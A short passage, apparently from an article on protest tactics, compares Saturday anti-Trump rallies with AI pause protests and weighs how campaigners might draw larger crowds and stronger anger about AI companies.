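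The anti-Trump rallies had several advantages over the AI protests. They took place on Saturdays in many towns, so few people had to travel far or miss work, and many Americans were already angry with Trump. Some opponents of the Iran war may also have felt that they had already protested by attending a rally against the president who started it.

Pause campaigners could copy the use of Saturdays and local sites, but they would struggle to arouse the same anger. Coxon's accusation that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" is a better start toward that than a forecast about machines that don't exist yet.
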